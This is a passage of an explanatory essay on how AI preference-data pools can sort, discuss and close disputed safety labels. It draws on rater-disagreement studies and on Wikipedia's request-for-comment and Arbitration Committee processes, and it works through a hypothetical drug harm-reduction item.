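In-house safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and they disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" for 30% of the conversations, and the reverse was true for 4%. In Coyne's terms, these mismatches are mistakes by the raters if their role was extension, but not if their role was to give evidence of the public's views.

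*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for a lynching tree, and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% chose "unsafe", compared with 36% of White raters. The paper suggests that generations of racial violence explain the difference. A mostly White pool of contributors might well have recorded the reply as safe.

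The researchers picked that conversation as an illustration, and the general pattern is weaker. When Homan and colleagues analysed the full dataset of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but combinations of the two did. For instance, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating. Age also mattered, though the paper is inconsistent about whether older raters saw more or less danger. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared five datasets and found the weakest demographic signal in DICES.

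Later work has also found modest group effects. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts, many deliberately chosen as borderline, for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompt features, such as a risk to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits. Raters' traits can't explain why some prompts were rated more harmful than others overall, so they must account for more of the disagreement on any single prompt than these figures suggest. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which applied the approach to AI-generated images, found that Black raters' judgments of bias were closer to policy-based assessments.

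A group pattern therefore supports treating a disagreement as sincere, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who rated AI answers about mental health disagreed because they worked from different frameworks and norms, not because of their demographics. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements. On synthetic data, it recovered the true answers better than traditional aggregation did. But such a model could discard a contributor's labels as noise if their values are unusual for their age, gender and race. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items needs more work.

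### Measuring disagreement and confidence

A pool can do a rough first sort with just the labels and a box for contributors to tick when they feel unsure. The measure comes from *Wikibench*, and for the drug item it works like this:

1. Code each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1.
2. Take the mean of the codes: (6 − 5)/11 = 1/11, or about 0.09.
3. Take the standard deviation, which shows how far the labels spread around that mean. Every code squared equals 1, so the formula reduces to √(1 − (1/11)²) = √(120/121), or about 0.996.
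4. Divide the number of unsure labels by the total: 2/11, or 18%.
5. Plot the item with the standard deviation on the horizontal axis and the unsure share on the vertical one.

A unanimous vote has a standard deviation of 0 and an even split has 1. A few dissenting votes raise the value quickly, with a 10–1 vote giving 0.57 and an 8–3 vote 0.89. If only two people have labelled an item and they disagree, it scores the maximum of 1, so the measure is not much use until more people have labelled the item.

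Each of the plot's four corners corresponds to a different kind of item. The last row of the table is the real drug item, and the votes in the other rows are invented.

| Vote | Unsure | Standard deviation | Likely kind of item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1 of 11 | 0 | Clear case |
| 11–0 | 7 of 11 | 0 | Edge case on which people still agree |
| 6–5 | 7 of 11 | 0.996 | Ambiguous item |
| 6–5 | 2 of 11 | 0.996 | Genuine difference of view |

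A clear case needs no further work. For an agreed edge case, the pool should store the low confidence with the label, or later contributors may cite the item as more certain than it is. An ambiguous item needs more information, such as the user's age or whether they have already taken the drug. The drug item itself is a confident difference, because contributors are split almost evenly and few are unsure.

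That makes it a candidate for adjudication, but the measure can only pick up doubts that people notice and report. Annotators who read the PostgreSQL prompt differently may all feel certain. Their item, which only needs a rewrite, would then be grouped with the drug item. A confident factual mistake would be grouped there too, so someone still has to read the annotators' reasons.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) ask annotators to mark the whole range of ratings they would accept for an item, rather than how sure they are, because people are generally bad at estimating their own certainty. Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. Disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap compared with what chance would produce. Suppose one person accepts anything from 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another accepts 0.7 to 0.9. Both ranges are 0.2 wide, so ambiguity is 0.2.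 The ranges don't overlap, whereas chance would give an overlap of 0.2, so disagreement is also 0.2. If both people had marked 0.2 to 0.4, disagreement would have been −0.8. Ranges suit pools that collect ratings, as PRISM does, better than pools that ask for a choice between two responses.

### What happens when contributors confer

Discussion is another test, because many mistakes disappear once people compare their reasons. The gains can be large when a question has a right answer. In a word-association game, crowdworkers who used *Cicero* (2018), a system for arguing in real time over several turns, raised their accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

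Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied which disagreements survive discussion. They gave 316 crowdworkers one of two tasks. Some decided whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, with no formal definition of sarcasm. Others used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. The workers first labelled the texts alone, then joined groups of three with one dissenter each. They discussed the case by text chat in two rounds and relabelled it privately, with the option of calling it irresolvable. The analysis covers 308 groups, a third of which had shrunk to two people.

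Agreement was less likely when more members of a group blamed the disagreement on personal preference, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. The coefficients in the paper's statistical model imply that, other things equal, if everyone in a group blamed personal preference, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of what they were if nobody did. For fuzzy definitions and contradictory evidence, the odds fell to just under a quarter. But the workers gave these explanations after the discussion, and some may have decided that a case was a matter of preference because they had failed to agree on it. A pool that wants to sort cases by these explanations should collect them before the discussion.

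The type of task was a poor guide to how hard a disagreement would be to resolve. Sarcasm caused more disagreement at the start, but sarcasm cases were no harder to resolve than the others once the model took the workers' explanations into account. So a pool probably shouldn't send every question about drugs straight to adjudication just because the subject is touchy. Contributors may also be unable to predict which items will divide people, since the workers' predictions of disagreement on the sarcasm task were no better than chance.

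Discussion improved accuracy on the 25 sentences with a known answer. Seeing how others had voted, without talking to them, produced no detectable gain, though only 26 people tried that version. When workers thought a case needed expertise, groups that reached agreement were more likely to settle on the wrong answer. A pool should therefore check B's factual claims even if all eleven contributors end up agreeing about them.

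In groups that began with a 2–1 split, the majority's view prevailed about half the time. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as evidence against groupthink. However, the other half includes groups that never agreed, so the result doesn't show that lone dissenters often persuaded the others.

Chen and Zhang tested whether ambiguity and disagreement need different remedies. Crowdworkers rated 50 word pairs for similarity and 50 online comments for toxicity. New workers then rated the same items with either added context, such as the preceding comment, or extra guidelines that small groups had written after discussing their disagreements. Context reduced ambiguity among the most ambiguous tenth of items by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement among the most disputed tenth by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments.

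A tenth of 50 is only five items, and items with extreme scores tend to score less extremely when rated again. But the mismatched remedy also included a second rating and produced no significant fall, so the matching does seem to matter.

Giving every item the same help worked less well. Adding context to every item reduced ambiguity, but average disagreement rose by 2.06% for words and 3.54% for comments, neither significantly. Adding guidelines to every item had no significant effect on ambiguity or disagreement. Chen and Zhang then simulated choosing the remedy item by item and leaving most items alone. Ambiguity and disagreement both fell on average, but not significantly. Sorting appears to help with the worst items, but whether it improves a whole dataset is still unproven.

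The guidelines also reduced disagreement by fixing what counts as toxic. Under one of them, comments about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic. Raters who follow it will agree more often, whatever they think of the comments. A similar guideline for the drug item, such as "harm-reduction advice is safe", would look like a clarification but would decide the dispute in favor of B.

### A sorting procedure

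Nobody has tested a full sorting procedure on a preference pool. The findings above suggest doing the cheap checks first and leaving discussion until late:

1. Look for slips. Show the item again to the people who labelled it, and check for changed answers and implausibly fast work.
2. Ask every contributor for a short reason, whether they are unsure, and whether they could accept the other response. If nearly everyone could accept either, keep the split and stop there.
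3. Calculate the standard deviation and the unsure share. If opinion is split and many people are unsure, add the missing context and collect new labels, because the old ones answer a different question.
4. Read the reasons even if everyone is confident. Check factual claims against sources, and rewrite the prompt or guideline if people have understood it differently.
5. Let those who still disagree discuss the item and relabel it privately, with "irresolvable" as an option.
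6. Send whatever is left to adjudication, with the reasons attached.

Suppose one of the six contributors who chose A for the drug item had pictured the user as a teenager. The item is revised to say that the user is 25, and all eleven contributors answer again. That contributor switches to B and the others keep their answers, so B now leads 6–5. The contributors still disagree about whether an assistant should help an adult take an illegal drug more safely, and that question can go to adjudication.

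Some items will be misclassified. If a contributor who supposedly made a mistake sees the correction and repeats the label with a reason, the label should no longer count as an error. The same applies if most of the supposed mistakes come from one group of contributors. If people still divide the same way after an item is rewritten, unclear wording was probably not the only cause. If several people switch as soon as they learn a fact or a detail about the user, the disagreement was probably not about values. A split classed as a matter of taste needs another look when someone objects that one of the answers could get a person hurt.

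## Discussing a contested item and closing the discussion

The drug item is still disputed after the sorting. The user is now 25. Six contributors prefer the harm-reduction advice in B, and five prefer the refusal in A. Wikipedia editors who had argued this long on a talk page could open a request for comment (RfC).

### From a neutral question to a closing statement

Amy Zhang (2019), in *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion*, describes how an RfC works on English Wikipedia:

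1. An editor writes a short, neutral question or proposal on the talk page and tags it as an RfC.
2. A bot lists the question by topic and notifies a random selection of editors who have volunteered for such requests. Anyone may also post a neutral notice on other pages.
3. Editors discuss the question in threads, for 30 days by default. About half of RfCs include a poll, in which people state a position and usually a reason.
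4. An uninvolved closer reads the discussion and writes a statement of the outcome.
5. Participants who object usually raise it with the closer. They can also ask for a review on a noticeboard that administrators watch.

The invitations do reach outsiders. In an average RfC, 56.5% of the participants had never edited that talk page before.

A leading question can bias the whole discussion. "Should the assistant abandon users who might die?" has its answer built in. A more neutral version would be "An adult says they will take this drug. Should the pool prefer A or B?" The question also has to tell people how the closer will use their answers. In 2022, a Wikipedia RfC on creating articles in bulk asked editors to rank seven options but left it unclear how to score the rankings. The three experienced closers, RoySmith, Katie and TheSandDoctor (2022), explain in *Arbitration Committee/Requests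 for comment/Article creation at scale/Closing statement* that they had to improvise a points system. They therefore had to choose a counting method after the answers were in, and different methods can produce different winners.

### Weighing arguments instead of counting them

Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, consensus depends on the strength of arguments, so "I just don't like it" usually carries no weight. The essay *Advice on closing discussions*, which is advice from editors rather than policy, explains how to apply this when closing a discussion. Closers describe what the participants have decided and do not decide for them. If a closer puts their own reasoning above the participants', editors call it a supervote.

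The closer gives little or no weight to reasons that rest on a misreading of the question or of a policy, or that have no connection to policy. The closer also ranks comments that only endorse an earlier one below more substantial ones. An argument from a core policy outweighs one from a style guideline. A good rebuttal weakens an argument, but a lack of replies proves little, because people may be tired of repeating themselves.

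Vote counts matter most when a policy needs interpreting, because they show which interpretation the community finds convincing. As a very rough guide, the essay puts most no-consensus results between 30% and 70% support. With eleven contributors, four to seven votes for B would fall in that range.

A vote count alone can't settle a disagreement because it depends on who turns up. People can skew it by canvassing (inviting those likely to agree with them) or by opening extra accounts. Chance can also skew it. If a large community were split exactly in half, eleven members drawn at random would divide 8–3 or more unevenly about 23% of the time.

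Volunteers aren't drawn at random either. Wikipedia editors choose which debates about deleting articles to join. *Survival of the Notable* (2024), a study of gender in these debates, traces research on who takes part back to Taraborelli and Ciampaglia, who found that participants tend to be either "inclusionists", who lean towards keeping articles, or "deletionists", who lean towards removing them. A pool of volunteers could easily split into similar camps over helping and refusing, and a vote on the drug item would then depend on which camp had more members online that week.

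Closers don't all agree on how much a majority should count. Of ten frequent closers interviewed for the RfC research, six insisted that an RfC is not a vote, while two thought the majority still mattered. Amy Zhang told MIT News that there is much less of a voting mentality in RfCs than in Wikipedia's other procedures. But most polls in RfCs leaned strongly one way, so counting votes and weighing arguments probably often lead to the same answer.

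Weighing gives the closer considerable power, and someone who wanted A to win could find reasons to discount the arguments for B. The essay's ideal closer doesn't care about the outcome, and anyone who wants to close a particular discussion probably shouldn't. For very contentious questions, the essay recommends a panel, typically of three administrators. Four of the ten closers interviewed had worked jointly and liked it. In one case, the closers analysed the discussion separately before comparing conclusions, and another interviewee said a second closer had corrected views he had got wrong. A pool could copy this by having two people read each difficult discussion independently.

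The standard that closers apply would be harder to copy. A pool's closer can dismiss factual mistakes, misreadings and reasons that the pool's specification rules out. Where the specification doesn't cover the question, "I think it's wrong to help with this" may be the most relevant thing a contributor can offer. A closer who ranked such convictions by quality would be imposing their own view, which Wikipedia editors call a supervote.

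Appeals are a check on closers, but editors seem to use them rarely. RfCs have no dedicated place for appeals. The best record is a list of 80 reviews from 2011 to mid-2017 that two editors mainly maintained by hand. Of those closings, 40% were upheld and 25% were withdrawn, overturned, reverted or reopened. The list is probably incomplete, and people appeal the closings they find most doubtful, so 25% is not the error rate for closings in general. Editors can also raise the question again if they have new arguments or circumstances have changed, though reopening a recent decision can count as disruptive.

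### Discussions that nobody closes

Jane Im led the main study of how RfCs end, with Amy Zhang among her colleagues. Im (2018), in *rfc.sql*, released the 7,316 discussions they had collected, which date from 2011 to 2017. The team could establish the ending of 7,087:

| Ending | What happened | RfCs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formally closed | An uninvolved editor wrote a closing statement | 4,086 | 58% |
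| Informally ended | An editor removed the RfC tag, for example because agreement was obvious | 672 | 9% |
| Stale | Nobody closed it, and a bot removed the tag | 2,329 | 33% |

The last figure probably overstates the failures a little. Participants sometimes reach agreement and forget to remove the tag, so the study counts their discussion as stale. But even the discussions that got a closing statement took an average of 46 days, about 17 of them after the last comment.

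To find out why discussions stall, the researchers read 40 unclosed RfCs and interviewed the ten closers. In 22 of the 40, participants had commented on the process itself, and in 14 of those there was a problem with what the RfC's opener had done, such as using vague or loaded wording or inviting people selectively. Four had turned into bickering. Six closers mentioned topics they didn't know enough about, and six described discussions too complicated to make sense of. Some also feared the consequences of closing a discussion. One had closed a dispute between two large factions, and opponents brought it up when the closer later applied for a role on the site.

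The team then trained models to predict which RfCs would go stale, using 61 features of the question, the discussion and the people in it. The best model was right 75.3% of the time, only eight percentage points better than always predicting that an RfC would be closed (67.2%). It did best with features that described the discussion's size and shape. RfCs with many comments and long chains of replies were more likely to go stale, and those with experienced participants were more likely to be closed. Accuracy was already above 70% a week after the question opened, early enough for someone to reword the question or look for a closer. These are correlations, though, so cutting a discussion short wouldn't necessarily attract a closer.

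The way an argument changes as it goes on may also be a warning sign. De Kock and Vlachos (2021), in *I Beg to Differ*, studied 7,425 disputes on article talk pages and tried to predict which would escalate to mediation by a volunteer. Editors can request mediation only after recent, extensive discussion on the talk page. Predictions improved when the models tracked how the wording changed during a conversation instead of averaging it. However, a dispute that never reached mediation may have ended because one side gave up, not because the editors agreed.

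A pool will probably run short of closers' time before anything else. Amy Zhang and her colleagues gave eight frequent closers Wikum, a tool for tagging comments, replacing groups of them with short summaries and then summarising the summaries. The six who worked alone spent between 28 minutes and two hours 38 minutes in the tool, on discussions of 45 to 139 comments. A discussion among eleven contributors would usually be shorter, but even at half an hour each, the roughly 600 safety disputes in MultiPref would take closers 300 hours. Wikipedia also has few closers. In the seven years the study covered, 759 people closed RfCs, and 57% of them closed just one.

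Programmers have a similar problem with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) found that some stall because of unresolved decisions or unclear standards for acceptance rather than unfinished work. It advises maintainers to state what would satisfy them and to record a short outcome once a discussion turns to design. They might accept the change with constraints, list the revisions needed, defer it with reasons or close it with an explanation. A pool could adopt this practice with little effort, along with a deadline after which somebody has to record one of these outcomes.

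### A field test with twelve editors

The closest direct test of labelling data through discussion is *Wikibench*, the tool in which editors keep their individual labels and agree on a primary one. Editors used it to label changes to Wikipedia articles so that the community could check the AI tools that look for vandalism. They labelled whether each change damaged the article and whether its author had acted in good faith. An earlier system, Wikilabels, had assigned each change to one editor, who worked alone on an external website.

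In *Wikibench*, the first label given to an item becomes its primary label, which anyone can then change. Someone whose label differs from the primary one sees a message encouraging discussion, and the software notifies earlier labelers when the primary label changes. The designers chose not to use the majority label because Wikipedia's norms favor discussion over polls.

Twelve editors used the tool for a week. The researchers offered each of them up to $150, which some declined, and asked for at least ten labels and three discussions on each of five days. All twelve exceeded the minimum of 50 labels, and half contributed more than 150. Together they labelled 757 changes.

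Their discussions often brought out something one person had missed. One editor saw nothing wrong with a picture of a Southeast Asian coffee product until a participant from Singapore pointed out the company logo, which made it a copyright violation. Other disagreements were not resolved by discussion. When a change split up a link, some participants called it damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others said that it made the text easier to read and that the guideline wasn't strictly mandatory.

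In one dispute, two participants gave opposite labels to a change that added links to a passage already full of them, and their disagreement led to a general discussion of what "damaging" means. The participants then rewrote the researchers' definition so that a change that makes an article neither better nor worse counts as "not damaging".

To check the labels, the researchers had included in the dataset 90 changes that already had a label from Wikilabels. They chose many of these because they were likely to provoke discussion, and had at least two of the twelve participants label each one. The primary labels differed from the Wikilabels ones on 33 changes, 27 of them on damage and 18 on intent, including 12 on both. Five other editors then discussed those 33 on ordinary Wikipedia pages, without seeing the earlier labels. Their conclusions tended to match the *Wikibench* labels rather than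 those from Wikilabels.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that discussion works better than voting. The old labels came from one person each, while the new ones came from several people who could also talk to each other. A majority vote among those people might have matched the five editors just as well. The check covered only 33 changes, all chosen because the old and new labels disagreed. The five editors also reached their answers through the kind of discussion that *Wikibench* imitates.

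Many of the primary labels in *Wikibench* hadn't been discussed by anyone. Only 57% of the 757 changes had labels from two or more people, so the "community" label for the other 43% was one editor's opinion. *Wikibench* also had no closer and no appeals, so it tested collective labelling without the last steps of an RfC. Its users could cite shared norms, which a pool's contributors would lack.

One participant worried that making everyone's labels visible would lead less prominent editors to follow the "big guys". A pool can reduce this risk by collecting all the individual labels before showing any.

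The choice of labels affected which AI tool appeared better. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an established vandalism detector called ORES scored 0.84 against the new labels, and its planned replacement scored 0.79. The replacement's developers had ranked the replacement higher, using records of which changes editors had undone. But editors undo changes for many reasons besides damage. In one case, a vandal repeatedly undid someone else's repair, and the replacement flagged the repair.

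### Structured argument and AI mediation

Some annotation systems show people arguments without an open discussion. In MicroTalk, which Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues built in 2016, crowdworkers first answer a question alone. Some then write a justification, and others reconsider their answers after reading one from the opposing side. On a difficult language task, this raised individual workers' accuracy by about 20%. The later system Cicero replaced this single exchange with a live argument. Both systems dealt with questions that have right answers, but contributors with opposing values might fully understand each other's justifications and still keep their labels.

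An AI system can also look for common ground directly. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in 2024. It works in rounds:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting method picks one.
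4. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and groups often moved closer together. The successful statements reflected the majority's position but also included the dissenters' points.

A mediator looks for wording that the members will accept, while the closer of an RfC reports which position has stronger support under the rules. The method would probably help more with rewriting the drug item's answers or drafting a guideline than with choosing between the two responses.

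Wikipedia's editors have been wary of handing such work to language models. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* recounts how Jimmy Wales tried ChatGPT as a reviewer of draft articles in 2025. It misidentified policies and suggested sources that didn't exist, and editors rejected his proposal to use it for guidance. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes a March 2026 guideline that bars text generated by language models from articles. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some of them after checking.

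Neither episode involved closing a discussion, and the Wales test provides little evidence about current models. A fairer test would be to give a model old RfCs with the closing statements removed and compare its conclusions with the human ones, including some that editors later overturned. Until a pool has run a similar test on its own discussions, a model could draft a summary that links each point to the original comments, and a human closer could check the links and write the outcome. The links matter because readers in an early laboratory test of Wikum wanted to go back to the original comments whenever they didn't trust a summary.

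### When there is no consensus

Plenty of discussions end without agreement even though everyone has behaved well. Wikipedia has a default for this, which depends on what the editors were discussing:

| Discussion without consensus | Usual result under the consensus policy |
|---|---|
| Deleting an article | Keep it |
| Changing an article's text | Keep the text as it was before |
| Contentious claims about a living person | Often remove them |
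| A disputed external link | Remove it until there is consensus to include it |
| An article's title | Keep the most recent stable title |

The exception for living people is precautionary, because a false claim could do real harm to someone who took no part in the discussion.

These defaults keep the encyclopedia usable, but they also favor one side, which can get its way without winning the argument as long as it prevents agreement. In *Consensus/Archive 20*, from the talk page of Wikipedia's consensus policy, an editor complains that when one group cites policy and the other asks for an exception without citing any, a long and heated argument almost always ends in "no consensus", and the exception stands.

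A new item in a pool has no earlier version to fall back on. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) describes how an uninvolved editor on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project for open data, may close a discussion without consensus and leave the issue open. But a pool's maintainers still have to decide what models will be trained on, and they have three main options.

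Dropping the item isn't necessarily neutral, because the reward model would still score answers to questions about party drugs, using what it had learned from less disputed items. If most of those items rewarded refusals, dropping this one would favor A. A pool that dropped every unresolved item would also lose the cases on which people's values differ most.

Marking a tie trains the reward model to give both responses equal scores. This suits contributors who find the responses equally good, but it misrepresents a community whose members disagree confidently. It also treats all splits alike. Under the formula that connects scores to choices, an 11–9 split for B corresponds to a lead of ln(11/9), or 0.20 points, and a 13–7 split to 0.62. Both splits fall within the essay's 30–70% range, and a tie would reduce both leads to zero.

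Keeping the split preserves the difference and the record of who disagreed and why. It seems the best choice for a dataset that others will reuse, because they can still turn a split into a tie or drop the item, but they can't recover discarded votes. However, it postpones the practical decision of how an assistant trained on a nearly even split should answer the user.

A pool could add a precautionary exception like Wikipedia's rule for living people. For instance, a response that could seriously injure someone might earn no reward until contributors agree that it is safe. On the drug item, however, each side believes the other's response is the dangerous one. Unless the exception covers harm from refusing as well as harm from helping, it will permanently favor the refusal side.

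### Closing the drug item

Suppose the pool's specification has two relevant rules. One requires the assistant to give adults accurate information that protects their safety, and the other forbids it from helping people break the law. A moderator posts the neutral question and invites nine more randomly chosen contributors. Everyone labels the item before seeing anyone else's label, then discusses it for two weeks. The final vote is 11–9 for B. The closer, who has not labelled any drug questions, sorts the reasons. The comments and numbers here are invented.

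| Choice | Reason | People | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | The safety rule covers someone who will take the drug anyway | 7 | Full |
| B | Agrees with an earlier comment | 2 | Some |
| B | A sounds preachy | 2 | Little, because the question is whether to help |
| A | The advice makes an illegal act easier, against the second rule | 5 | Full |
| A | Taking drugs is wrong | 2 | Little, because the specification doesn't make this a reason to refuse |
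| A | B understates the danger of mixing two substances | 2 | None, because a toxicology reference supports B |

The reasons given full weight split 7–5, or 58% for B. Adding the two people who only agreed with others makes it 9–5, or 64%. Also giving full weight to the two who think drug use is wrong makes it 9–7, or 56%. All three results fall between 30% and 70%, so the closer doesn't have to decide how much weight those comments deserve. It matters more that each side relies on a rule and the specification doesn't rank the two. If the specification had put adults' safety first, the closer could have found consensus for B, even if A had narrowly won the vote.

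The closing statement might read:

> Nobody has disputed the toxicology reference, and contributors on both sides want the helpline included. They disagree about whether the assistant should give the advice. Supporters of B rely on the safety rule and supporters of A on the rule against helping people break the law. The specification does not rank these rules. There is no consensus for a primary label. The item keeps all 20 individual labels and the reasons for them.

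If the pool had given its contributors the authority to decide, it would have announced a vote in advance instead of seeking consensus, and B would have won 11–9. Under the consensus procedure, a contributor who thinks the closer misread the comments can ask someone else to review them. Anyone who wants to reopen the question itself should bring a new fact or argument, or wait until the rules change.

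## When a panel should rule, and on what

The discussion of the drug item ended with an 11–9 vote and no consensus, so contributors on either side may want someone with more authority to decide. On English Wikipedia, the last resort is the Arbitration Committee (ArbCom), a panel of 15 editors elected by the community. ArbCom can ban people from the site, but it would refuse to choose between A and B because it judges how editors behave and leaves the content of articles to them.

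### How a case reaches the committee

Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, created ArbCom in December 2003 because edit wars were getting out of hand. Under Wikipedia's arbitration policy, *Arbitration/Policy*, which editors ratified in 2011, the committee makes final, binding decisions, mainly on serious conduct disputes that the community has failed to resolve. It also hears appeals from banned editors, decides whether administrators keep their powers, and handles matters too private for public discussion. A case goes through these steps:

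1. An editor files a request. Wikipedia's arbitration requests page describes arbitration as a last resort, and the committee declines premature requests.
2. Other editors comment, and the arbitrators vote on whether to take the case. They accept it if the votes in favor outnumber those against by four, or if a majority of arbitrators is in favor.
3. The parties and anyone else with an interest post evidence.
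4. On a workshop page, they suggest what the decision should say and criticise each other's suggestions.
5. The arbitrators vote on a proposed decision and then on closing the case.

The formal stages can be fairly quick. *Palestine-Israel articles 5* (Bri, 2024), a report in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, gives the timetable of one large case. Editors had until 14 December 2024 to submit evidence and another week for the workshop. The arbitrators aimed to decide by 11 January and closed the case on 23 January. But most disputes that reach the committee have already lasted months or years, according to *Canceling Disputes* (Grisel, 2023).

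A decision has four parts: the principles that apply, findings of fact about what each person did, remedies (ArbCom's word for penalties and other orders), and arrangements for enforcing them. The arbitrators vote on each finding and remedy separately, so one can agree that an editor insulted people and still oppose a ban. They can also pass several versions of the same point. According to Wikipedia's *Proposed decision* page, this rarely matters for principles and findings, but contradictory remedies can cause serious problems.

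Hoffman and Mehra (2009), in *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder*, found that Wikipedia's arbitrators passed almost all findings and remedies unanimously or by a large majority. Arbitrators told them that this took a good deal of private negotiation, which was expressly meant to make them appear united. The published votes may therefore understate how much they disagreed. To learn how divided a panel was, a pool's organizers should ask members to record a first vote before they confer.

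### Why ArbCom leaves content alone

Wikipedia's editors could not agree on whether Charles Darwin's article should mention that he and Abraham Lincoln were born on the same day, 12 February 1809. They went through two polls, comments from outside editors, a request for mediation and finally arbitration, where they submitted more than 30,000 words of evidence. ArbCom banned two editors from the site for a month for failing to cooperate with others and barred one of them from articles about either man. It did not decide whether the article should mention the shared birthday, so the remaining editors could continue to debate it.

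The people planning the committee in January 2004 quickly decided that it would not hear disputes about whether an article was true. Mark Pellegrini, an arbitrator, later told Hoffman and Mehra that the policy was to punish bad behavior and let the community handle the articles. This division of labor is also practical, because an arbitrator who knows nothing about Darwin can still see from Wikipedia's log of every edit who kept undoing whose work.

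The line between conduct and content is less clear than the policy suggests. Misrepresenting a source counts as misconduct, but an arbitrator has to compare the source with the article to establish it. Breaking the neutrality policy also counts, and establishing that can require judging how much space a view deserves. Grisel argues that experienced editors take advantage of this overlap by turning content disputes into conduct disputes, where their knowledge of the rules gives them an advantage.

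### Which misconduct leads to a ban

Hoffman and Mehra, who are law professors, collected 283 cases that ArbCom had resolved between January 2005 and September 2007. They set aside 15, such as cases that had settled or been dismissed, and worked through the other 268 with a team of students, recording what misconduct the arbitrators found and what they did about it. A statistical model then estimated how likely each penalty was for each kind of misconduct. These are its estimates for a ban from the whole site, which usually lasted a year:

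| Misconduct found | Chance of a site ban |
|---|---|
| Breaking editing policies only | 6% |
| An average mix of findings | 16% |
| Either impersonation or anti-social behavior | About 21% |
| Both impersonation and anti-social behavior | 38% |

Impersonation mostly means secretly using several accounts, and anti-social behavior covers insults, harassment and vandalism. People who broke editing policies were more likely to lose access to a subject than to the site. When the committee found that someone had broken these policies, the chance of a ban from a whole subject rose from about 15% to about 40%, and violations of the neutrality policy contributed most to the increase. The committee was generally lenient. In an average case, it had a 63% chance of issuing a caution or putting someone on probation.

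Hoffman and Mehra conclude that the system removes people who can't work with others and keeps those who merely argue too hard or break the editing rules. They think this suits an encyclopedia whose articles improve through argument. Someone who slants an article at least wants to write articles, and may do useful work after a warning or a year away from the subject.

The data don't show whether this happened, because they end with the rulings. The arbitrators also wrote the findings as well as the penalties. If they sometimes agreed on a ban first and then wrote findings to justify it, the findings and penalties would match more closely than the misconduct alone would explain. Even so, the difference between 6% and 38% is large, and a pool could reasonably copy the priorities behind it. It could let a contributor who keeps ignoring the guidelines on drug questions move to questions about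 cookery or software, but remove someone who votes from five accounts.

### Whether well-connected editors get off lightly

Grisel examined all 524 cases that ArbCom decided between February 2004 and July 2020 and interviewed 28 people, including arbitrators and editors who had been parties to cases. Grisel measured an editor's standing by counting their edits to the pages where Wikipedians discuss policy and governance. The median for all parties was 1,170 edits to the policy pages and 218 to their discussion pages.

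Penalties tended to be harsher for editors with lower counts. Prominent editors were more likely to get an admonishment (a formal reprimand) than a ban. There were two exceptions. People who received only a warning, the mildest penalty, also had low counts. Those who lost their powers as administrators had high counts (medians of 2,738 and 487.5), but only prominent editors become administrators.

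Editors who spend years discussing the rules may know them better and break them less seriously, which would make the lighter penalties fair. Or the committee may hesitate to punish people with many friends. The counts fit both explanations, so Grisel turned to the interviews, which mostly support the second. One arbitrator said the committee gives longtime contributors more leeway, and a former arbitrator said it is very hard to go against a large enough group. Editors described rallying their allies quietly, because the rules forbid recruiting supporters, and then seeing those allies appear in the public statements. In a case about one editor's automated edits, 18 people who were not otherwise involved made statements for or against him, and many praised or criticised his earlier work.

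Grisel concludes that ArbCom often ends disputes by penalising the weaker side, because this upsets the fewest people. The interviews make some favoritism hard to deny, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is, because some interviewees had lost their cases and had reason to blame the committee. Grisel also doesn't report cutting off the edit counts at the date of each ruling. If the counts include later edits, editors who received long bans would have lower counts partly because they were banned.

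*Conflict and Control* (Narayan, Smith and colleagues, 2024) also found that standing matters, at an earlier stage of the process. Across 1,483 requests for arbitration from 2004 to 2023, the committee's decision to accept a request was associated with the filer's standing, measured by their role on the site, their time there and their number of edits. People who took part in the deliberations were also far more experienced than the average editor. The link between standing and acceptance could reflect favoritism, but experienced editors may also file better requests because they have learned what the committee accepts.

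*Centralization and the Impact of Community Stature on English Wikipedia's Dispute Resolution Process* (Narayan, 2025), a follow-up covering 203 cases from 2008 to 2024, found that editors of higher standing tended to get warnings and less experienced ones tended to get bans. The result for bans agrees with Grisel's, but the one for warnings does not. The two studies cover different years and measure standing differently, which may explain the conflict.

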